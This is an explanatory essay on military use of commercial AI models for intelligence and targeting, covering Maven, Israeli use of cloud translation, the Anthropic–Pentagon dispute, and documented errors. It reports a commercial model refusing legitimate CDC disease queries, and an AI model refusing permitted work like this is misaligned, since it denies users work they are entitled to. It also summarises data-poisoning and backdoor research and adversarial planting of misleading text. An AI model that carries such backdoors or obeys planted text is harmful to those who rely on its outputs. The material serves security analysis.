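# Are commercial foundation models reliable and secure enough for military intelligence and targeting?

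## Why militaries use commercial AI models, and for what

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on very large amounts of data, that others can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude run on commercial foundation models, which OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic sell to the public and to businesses. Armed forces now also run these models inside their systems for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the work of finding out what is where and what might be worth striking.

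Militaries, companies and researchers disagree about whether the models are reliable and secure enough for that work. A mistranslated sentence can put the wrong man on a list of targets, and an enemy who tampers with a model can influence the decisions of an army that trusts it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that nobody can secure or trust commercial models enough for targeting. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War) disagrees, as do the Israeli military and Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to governments. They say that AI makes intelligence faster and better and that a person stays in control. Anthropic's position is somewhere between the two.

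Reporting on military AI often uses "AI" for different kinds of system. Armies had AI before ChatGPT, mostly narrow systems that engineers built for one military job, such as a computer-vision model that picks out vehicles in drone video or a program that scores people by how closely their records match those of known fighters. Engineers can adapt a foundation model to a new job far more easily. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the example of a customer-support language model that an intelligence service repurposes for analysis. Hickey worries about the diplomatic effects, because rival states cannot easily tell civilian use from military use, but the same ease of conversion explains why defence ministries find the models attractive. Both kinds of AI are usually part of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers or ranks information or recommends actions while a person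 formally decides.

### From a phone call to a strike

No public account follows one intercepted call through to a strike, but two accounts together cover most of the steps. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) of the Associated Press, uses internal company data and interviews with Israeli officers to describe the early steps in Israel. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers the later steps. Palantir's Maven Smart System, used across the US military, combines sensor and intelligence data and helps propose targets.

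An intelligence service might record a call in Arabic between two men, one of whom it already watches. It stores the audio with the time of the call and the speakers' names and numbers. A speech model transcribes the audio, and a translation model translates the Arabic into Hebrew. Commercial products do the transcription and translation. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues at the AP that the army uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile, transcribe and translate the calls, texts and audio messages it collects through mass surveillance. Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied the army with Azure AI services, including language translation, Fortune reported. Company data that the AP reporters reviewed showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but didn't show which OpenAI models.

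Another use is search. The officer said he relied on Azure to find terms and patterns in huge bodies of text, such as a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or a passage where one person gives another directions. A language model can also summarise what it finds and answer questions about it. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, one Maven tool lets users analyse documents they upload, and another gives them interactive assistants that draw on their organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time.

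To turn the directions in the call into a location on a map, the Israeli army cross-references the text with its own purpose-built AI. Israeli officers have described one in-house program, called Lavender, that rates residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Lavender is not a foundation model. Neither are the computer-vision models in Maven that find possible targets in satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen.

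The next step is target nomination, which means proposing a person, building or object for attack before legal and command approval. A Maven user selects a detected object, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, taking into account time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. People approve each of these steps, at least formally. Maven's users validate the vision models' labels, and the Israeli military told the AP that its analysts independently examine targets with high-ranking officers and weigh the military advantage against the collateral damage.

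The language model is used mostly in the early stages, several steps before anyone discusses a weapon. This makes its role look clerical, but it also makes its mistakes harder to notice. By the time a nomination reaches the officer who approves it, a machine translation may be one line in a file beside a name and a location. Checking that line means going back to the original audio, which Mednick and colleagues report takes an extra step.

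### How the companies came in

Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and later produced the Maven Smart System. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract.

Before 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day the company deleted the ban on military uses, The Intercept (2024) reported. In *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*, Robson (2024) reports a spokesperson's explanation that customers still could not use the tools to harm people, develop weapons or carry out communications surveillance, but that the company wanted to allow national security projects such as its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By March 2024, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly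 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The army bought the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, so OpenAI's policy gave readers little information about where its models were being used.

Other developers moved toward military work within about a year. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama, its freely downloadable model, to US national security agencies and their contractors. The same month Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced they would bring Claude to classified US networks. In December OpenAI joined Anduril, an American weapons maker, to work on defences against drones. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use its AI for weapons and surveillance. Europe has a smaller partnership like that of OpenAI and Anduril. Mistral, a French model developer, and Helsing,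 a German company that makes military AI and drones, agreed in early 2025 to build defence models together.

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The firms were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps on its own instead of answering single questions. The Pentagon did not specify the missions.

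In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Gemini was the first model available, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million people use the portal, about half a million of them using AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported an official count of more than 2 million weekly users, so the two officials must have counted differently or used figures from different dates. Neither figure is strong evidence about targeting, because the portal handles sensitive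 but unclassified work such as planning, logistics and travel forms. Mazol said, however, that the department will also extend frontier models (the most advanced ones) to its secret and top-secret networks.

Maven matters more for targeting, and Claude was long the only frontier language model in it. In 2026, Anthropic refused to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the vendor. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court, and began replacing its model. In September, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the wider transition was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).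 He said Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael's department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and he did not compare the models' accuracy.

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted in October that the military had stopped relying on Claude. But the press reports they link to on how hard it is to remove Claude date from March. For Maven itself, Michael's later account is probably the better source.

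Use of the Maven Smart System has meanwhile grown quickly. Mazol said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, with much of the growth coming after the war with Iran began. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October. Public information has not kept up with this growth. President Trump ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees Maven, to be rebranded as the Super Intelligence Office. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts urged the renamed office to share the kind of information it used to supply.

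### The case for using them

Militaries adopt commercial AI models partly because they have too few analysts for the data they collect. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones filmed around the clock, and some of the footage was never watched. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. *Sensing the Threat*, a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank on technology and security, says of imagery that "no workforce—however skilled—can keep pace with it unaided". The reasoning of its author, Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence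 Agency, also applies to intercepted speech, since an army can easily record more Arabic than its Arabic speakers can listen to.

Militaries also use commercial models to work faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that targeting used to take eight or nine systems and now takes one. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By Stanley's count, it struck 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

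The numbers are impressive, but they measure output, not how many of the 13,000 targets were the right ones. They are also weaker evidence for foundation models than they may seem. The Scarlet Dragon result comes largely from before November 2024, when Palantir and Anthropic announced that Claude would come to classified networks, so it was probably due mostly to computer vision and a shared map. The only public estimate that separates out the language models is a large claim from a single anonymous official, who told Manson that they add a fivefold increase in targeting speed on top of the tenfold increase from computer vision.

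Competition with China makes the case for using commercial models more urgent. Pierson reports that the Chinese armed forces have spread computer vision across many missions and connected it to command systems, and that they gain from "persistence and scale, not perfection" even where individual systems are less sophisticated than American ones. She compares a hesitant United States to France in 1940, which had more tanks than Germany but lost in six weeks because Germany had reorganised its forces around a new way of fighting. China can also use foreign models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama. If the United States had refused to use such models, China could still have downloaded them. Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer as saying, about calls to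 slow AI development, that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

Pierson's preference for scale over perfection suits tasks such as tracking ships across the South China Sea, where false alarms are tolerable because someone checks them. She concedes in a footnote that targeting is more demanding. Analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank, but a decision to strike may depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Such fine distinctions require labelled data that is hard to obtain and becomes outdated as an enemy modifies its equipment.

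Militaries could build their own models instead of buying them, and Mazol says the Pentagon tried. At the start of the second Trump administration, he says, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, and they had "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Michael argues that because the lead changes hands so often ("every month this industry changes"), the military should hold several commercial models at once and never again depend on one. Pierson wants agencies to "buy commercial first" because traditional procurement freezes software at the moment of approval, which she thinks guarantees that it will be obsolete. Palantir presents its platform as model-agnostic, so that customers can swap one supplier's model for another's.

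This is the strongest part of the adopters' case. Even Toh and Mullins, who criticize the Pentagon's dependence on technology companies, accept that buying commercial technology can save money and bring in private-sector innovation. But they argue that a military that rents its models has little capacity to control or oversee them, and they want the government to rebuild enough of its own expertise to do so.

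Finally, adopters say that a person decides. Pierson says "Machines see first. Humans decide", and compares the arrangement to radiology, where software makes the first pass over a scan and a doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. The Israeli military told the AP that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy" and had helped minimise civilian casualties many times. It supplied no figures and declined to answer detailed questions about its use of American commercial products, so its statement covers in-house and purchased AI tools together.

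Some people inside the US government are less enthusiastic than others. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". The official was complaining about missing features rather than mistakes by the models. The official could finish in 20 minutes at home, with a paid subscription to Claude, what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or to connect the model to an inbox. Stanley also raised a practical concern, saying that the department lacks the computing capacity to put AI into everything and must choose models "fit for purpose".

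### Anthropic's middle position

Anthropic, which sells to the military, has the most developed position between the two camps. Its chief executive set out the company's terms on 26 February 2026, during the contract dispute, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the department widely used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets.

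Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better models would not remove. His main reason for refusing autonomous weapons was technical. He said that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" and that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot exercise the judgement that trained troops show. In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered two days later, he said the underlying problem was the "basic unpredictability" of current models, and that the company was not categorically against fully autonomous weapons. His objection to these weapons could therefore lapse as models improve.

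It is unclear how much the models would have to improve, because Amodei gave no error rate or threshold, and his statement was part of a contract negotiation. He also set his limit at the moment of firing, although the problem he described begins earlier. A model too unpredictable to select a target alone is just as unpredictable when it translates the call or summarises the file that leads to a target's nomination. Anthropic accepts these earlier uses because a person comes between the model and the strike, so its position holds only to the extent that this person catches the model's errors.

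The Pentagon's objection was instead about authority. Michael said the rules of the US military could not rest "in the hands of one private company". Amodei partly agreed, telling his interviewer that private companies could not keep deciding such questions in the long run and that Congress should set the limits. The two sides hardly discussed reliability itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the department had not accepted.

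## The security case against commercial models

Anthropic refused to supply autonomous weapons because its model might make mistakes. A model can also go wrong because an enemy has tampered with it. *Mind the Gap*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of Signal, the messaging service, argues that commercial models leave armies open to such tampering. The paper came out in October 2024, before the Pentagon signed its large contracts with four AI developers. Later evidence supports some steps in its argument better than others.

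### From chemical weapons to target lists

Khlaaf and colleagues first criticize governments for concentrating on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and for using computing power as the warning sign. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model of the time reached that threshold, and a small model tuned for one military job can do it better than a large general one. The rules therefore missed intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), where armies were already using AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the criticism of thresholds is out of date, but the revocation placed no new controls on ISTAR.

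Developers train commercial models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Data used for advertising can also help an intelligence service find people. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that the models will connect this data to "automated weapons' target lists", as in-house Israeli systems such as Lavender did with other personal data, and that adversaries will exploit it too. An attacker who can only send a model questions may still be able to learn whether a given record was in its training data, recover some of that data, or use the answers to train a copy. In that case, keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) secret would protect little. Khlaaf and colleagues add that "machine unlearning", which tries to remove a person's data after training, can itself expose the data.

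The evidence shows that models leak information, but not that an enemy can extract a usable file on a particular person from a current commercial model. The extraction study that critics cite most often recovered training data from image generators. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* covers copying only part of a model, and the unlearning study found, in the words of its title, that "simple models are vulnerable". An army that already intercepts someone's calls also has little need for whatever a model memorised about him.

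What a model can do with data an agency already holds may matter more. Amodei made this point in emails to the Pentagon, writing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law did not anticipate. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the emails in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

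Khlaaf and colleagues also discuss deliberate attacks. An attacker can jailbreak a model with an input that gets it to ignore its restrictions, or poison its training data so that it misbehaves later, perhaps through a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Khlaaf and colleagues say that defences have failed and that it is "always possible" to construct attacks that work across all existing models. Past attacks can't prove that this is always possible, but they give buyers good reason to distrust any vendor who calls a safeguard reliable.

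Khlaaf and colleagues' last argument concerns traceability, a documented record of every component, data source and worker that went into a system. Militaries normally require it for critical equipment, but commercial models lack it because developers train them on huge collections of web text and pay many people to label data and rate answers. Any of those people could damage the model, by accident or on purpose. Debates about human control usually consider the officer who approves a decision but leave out the people who shaped the model years earlier. Khlaaf and colleagues also quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who found that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

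They conclude that it "may be necessary" to keep military AI and personal data apart from commercial models.

### How few documents can poison a model

When Khlaaf and colleagues wrote, researchers usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, even that share is more text than an attacker could practically supply, so larger models seemed to have some protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

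The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

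The same pattern held in fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a trained model to a task. The backdoor made a version of Meta's Llama comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The poisoned model scored about as well as a clean one on standard tests. Experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. This is directly relevant to military use because developers and contractors fine-tune commercial models on military data.

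Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a working attack on a targeting system. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models then receive, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model is also small by current standards. Because gibberish is easy to notice, an enemy would probably prefer something subtler, such as a translation that leaves out one name. The researchers do not know whether more complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

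Even so, the study removes one of the better reasons to think size protects a model. Clean training seems to help, so "no reliable cure" may be slightly too strong. But a buyer who doesn't know the trigger has no simple way to tell whether it worked.

### What a classified network stops

Armies can prevent several of these attacks by running a model on a closed network. Outsiders cannot query the model to extract data, and the vendor does not see what analysts type. This largely solves the problem Craig Martell raised when he was the Pentagon's AI chief, that anything typed into a public AI tool was as good as published. No party in the California case disputes that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

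A closed network does not protect against poisoning that happened before delivery. It also lets in text that the enemy wrote, because intelligence systems are meant to read such text. People who suspect that someone is listening can choose their words, and a captured document can contain a passage meant to mislead a model. Khlaaf and colleagues raise a similar problem with public sources, which misinformation and military deception already distort. They point to Primer, a defence contractor that advertised a platform that automatically writes targeting reports from these sources.

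| Threat | Effect of a closed classified network |
|---|---|
| Outsiders question the model to extract data | Stops them, but not insiders |
| Outsiders try to jailbreak the model | Stops direct access, but they can practise on a public version |
| The enemy plants misleading text in material that analysts collect | None |
| Someone poisons the data before delivery | None |
| A data worker or contractor corrupts the fine-tuning | None, if the work happens before installation |
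| The vendor changes or disables the installed model | Stops it until the military installs a new version |

The network protects a model only after it arrives, and most of a commercial model's relevant history comes before that. The attacks that can still succeed are therefore mostly ones that traceability would address.

### What accreditation certifies

Accreditation is official permission to run software on a network of a given secrecy level. In June 2025, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorised Anthropic's Claude at FedRAMP High and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these as the highest cloud-security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance,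 which allows a company to support classified projects.

The cloud certifications cover hosting, including who can log in, how the provider protects stored data, and how it responds to an intrusion. The facility clearance applies to the company. Neither shows whether the model translates Palestinian Arabic correctly or whether anyone poisoned its training data, so a model on a secure network can still give wrong answers.

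The Pentagon separately tests Claude's answers before it approves a new version. It and its cloud providers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare the responses with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Lin's account of them includes no scores or pass mark, so it does not show how well the models perform.

Lin also observed that the Pentagon had never explained why such tests would miss hidden flaws. According to Souly and colleagues, ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. This justifies caution about any vendor's model, so it gave the Pentagon no particular reason to single out Anthropic's.

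### Models built only for the military

If nobody can trace a commercial model, an army could build its own. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest investigating this option but do not promise it would work. They warn that military-only models would still be inaccurate and that attackers could still extract data from the models' answers.

The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been training a large language model on intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages, many of them from Palestinians under occupation. Officers wanted a system that could answer questions about the people they were monitoring. Commercial models of the time handled formal written Arabic better than the spoken dialects people use on the phone.

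Such a model partly solves the traceability problem, because the unit knows where its recordings came from. It may also handle dialect better, which matters when the evidence is a phone call, but no public error rate confirms this. A model trained on real conversations can still invent a detail or misread a joke. Its training data also comes from people under surveillance, some of whom will have been lying or speaking in code.

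Separating military from commercial AI could worsen the problem of personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues worry about private information that commercial developers collect more or less indiscriminately, but Unit 8200 collected private conversations on purpose and built its model around them. A separate military model could therefore be easier to trace but also a more powerful tool for surveillance. The military would also lose the fast improvement that led the Pentagon to buy commercial models.

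### The vendor as a security risk

The Pentagon has worried more about the security risk from the company that supplies the model than about poisoned data. In autumn 2025, during talks about Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into every AI contract.

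Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

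Michael, who had led the negotiations, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He argued that the company's terms gave it a veto over military decisions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

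*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

Militaries can reasonably worry that a vendor could disrupt their use of a model, even without remote access to it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could do serious harm.

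Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch. It said that its two remaining bans existed only in the contract, and that it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Lin found these facts undisputed. On 27 August 2026 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that open disagreement over a contract did not fit that description. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say "we are very close here".

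By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It said a lack of trust set Anthropic apart from other developers.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court hearing the challenge to the other designation, declined to suspend the label during an active military conflict. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges pressed the point about unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". On 25 September, the court upheld the label 2-1, with Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas in the majority.

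The majority required no hostile motive because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person". It focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas responded to the argument that Anthropic cannot alter an installed model by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

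Katsas correctly identifies a limit of isolation. A closed network protects one version of a model, but a military that wants the next version has to trust the vendor again. The same applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train their own models. They have accepted an "all lawful uses" clause, which removes a contractual obstacle but does not make their training data easier to inspect. Buying from several vendors, as Michael recommends, reduces the harm if one withdraws, but it also gives the military more supply chains that it cannot trace.

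Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress aimed the law at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as Burke Kappler recounts in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That could affect safety as well as business, because a vendor would have a strong reason not to restrict its model's use even for a task where it knows the model is unreliable.

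On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

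## What is known of errors in war

A model can also mislead an army without enemy tampering. The fullest public evidence comes from an Associated Press investigation, published in February 2025, into the American technology that Israel used in Gaza and Lebanon. The AP interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. The AP also reviewed internal company data and documents, including one with the terms of a $133 million contract between Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry.

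The nearly 200-fold rise in this company data measures how heavily the army used the tools, not how often they were wrong. The investigation's evidence of mistakes comes from what a few officers remembered.

### A mistranslated word and an exam list

One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case he described, the software chose the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person checking the translation didn't notice at first. People who had only talked about payments could have ended up on target lists. The officer, who was there by chance, caught the problem.

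This is probably the closest public case from recent wars to an error by a commercial foundation model, but the evidence is incomplete. The officer did not name the software. Since the army translates calls on Azure, the mistranslations most likely came from a commercial product, but the army also develops its own language software, including the Arabic model that The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) describes. A commercial translation service may also run on a model built only for translation, which would not be a foundation model. The officer also did not link any of the mistranslations he had seen to a particular strike or victim.

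The same officer found a second mistake. Several people's profiles had an Excel spreadsheet attached, titled with the Arabic word for "finals". It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high-school students from one area of Gaza, and the system had taken them for potential militants. The spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in the files. The officer said those Palestinians could have been wrongly flagged if he had not caught the mistake.

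He did not say what kind of AI had processed the spreadsheet. A program that only matches names and links between files could easily make this mistake. A current language model, given the whole document, would probably recognise it as an exam list, so the case may count slightly in favour of newer models.

Neither story helps much in estimating how often such errors happen. Officers can describe only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and an unnoticed mistake would look like an ordinary target. But two examples from one officer could also be rare exceptions among very many correct translations. The investigation gives no error rate for Arabic, but notes that transcription and translation models typically perform best in English.

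### Words that nobody spoke

Whisper, an OpenAI speech model that transcribes and translates many languages, including Arabic, can fail in a way that is harder to catch. Mednick and colleagues report that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can make up text no one said, and that the invented text has included racial commentary and violent rhetoric.

An Arabic speaker can check the translation of an ambiguous word against the original word in the transcript. But if the speech model writes a threat that nobody spoke into the Arabic transcript, and a second model translates it accurately, a reviewer who compares the two texts will find that they agree. The reviewer would have to listen to the recording to find the error. Invented violence is an especially bad fault in a system that searches calls for suspicious speech.

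Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School speaking in a personal capacity, asked whether armies should base such decisions on "things that the model could be making up". The question is fair, but there is no public evidence that Whisper transcribed an intercepted call in Gaza or that an invented sentence contributed to a strike. The company data did not show which OpenAI models the army used.

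The Israeli military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation it uses to identify a target. In the "payment" case, a person was checking the translation but initially missed the error.

### A family's car in Lebanon

The investigation also examines an Israeli airstrike that killed four civilians in November 2023. Hoda Hijazi was driving away from fighting near the Lebanese border with her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14, when the strike hit their car. Only Hijazi survived. Shortly before the strike, a shop's security camera filmed her and one of the girls loading jugs of water into the car. The family says the footage proves that Israeli drones should have seen the women and children.

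An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years. In this case, he said, it had likely pinpointed a house, and other intelligence could have placed a person there. At some point the car left the house, and people in the targeting room would have decided to strike. Earlier faulty information could have pointed to the wrong house, or the military could have hit the wrong vehicle. A second source with knowledge of the strike confirmed it was a mistake but did not explain how it happened.

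A military spokesperson denied that AI systems were used during the strike itself and refused to say whether AI had helped select the target. The officer's account is partly a reconstruction, and the army pinpoints locations with its in-house systems. No public evidence connects a commercial model to these deaths. Sources told the reporters that it is extremely hard to tell when AI has caused an error, because armies combine it with so many other kinds of intelligence, including reports from human informants.

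### Microsoft's response

In February 2025 Microsoft declined to comment on the investigation. In May it published an unsigned statement about an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm it did not name. The company said it had found "no evidence" that the Israeli military had broken its terms of use, or that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

Microsoft's finding of no evidence of harm is weak, because the company could have found none whether or not harm had occurred. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft conceded it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. The company did not publish the outside firm's report or say whether the Israeli military was consulted for either review. It also declined to answer questions about how its models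 helped translate and sort the intelligence behind airstrikes.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft acted because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the models made mistakes. Workers at Microsoft and Google had campaigned against their companies' contracts with Israel, and Google fired about 50 of them in 2024 over a sit-in.

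### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known claims about AI errors in Gaza concern Lavender and Gospel. The Israeli military built both programs for itself, so their mistakes are not evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. Gospel, which it launched in early 2021, sorts through digitised intelligence and suggests targets for strikes.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender's mistakes comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024. According to their account, as Fortune (2024) summarises it, the military trained Lavender on photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections to recognise the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives. The training data also included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If the program learned from them as examples of militants, it would tend to give high scores to other people who live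 and communicate like rescue workers.

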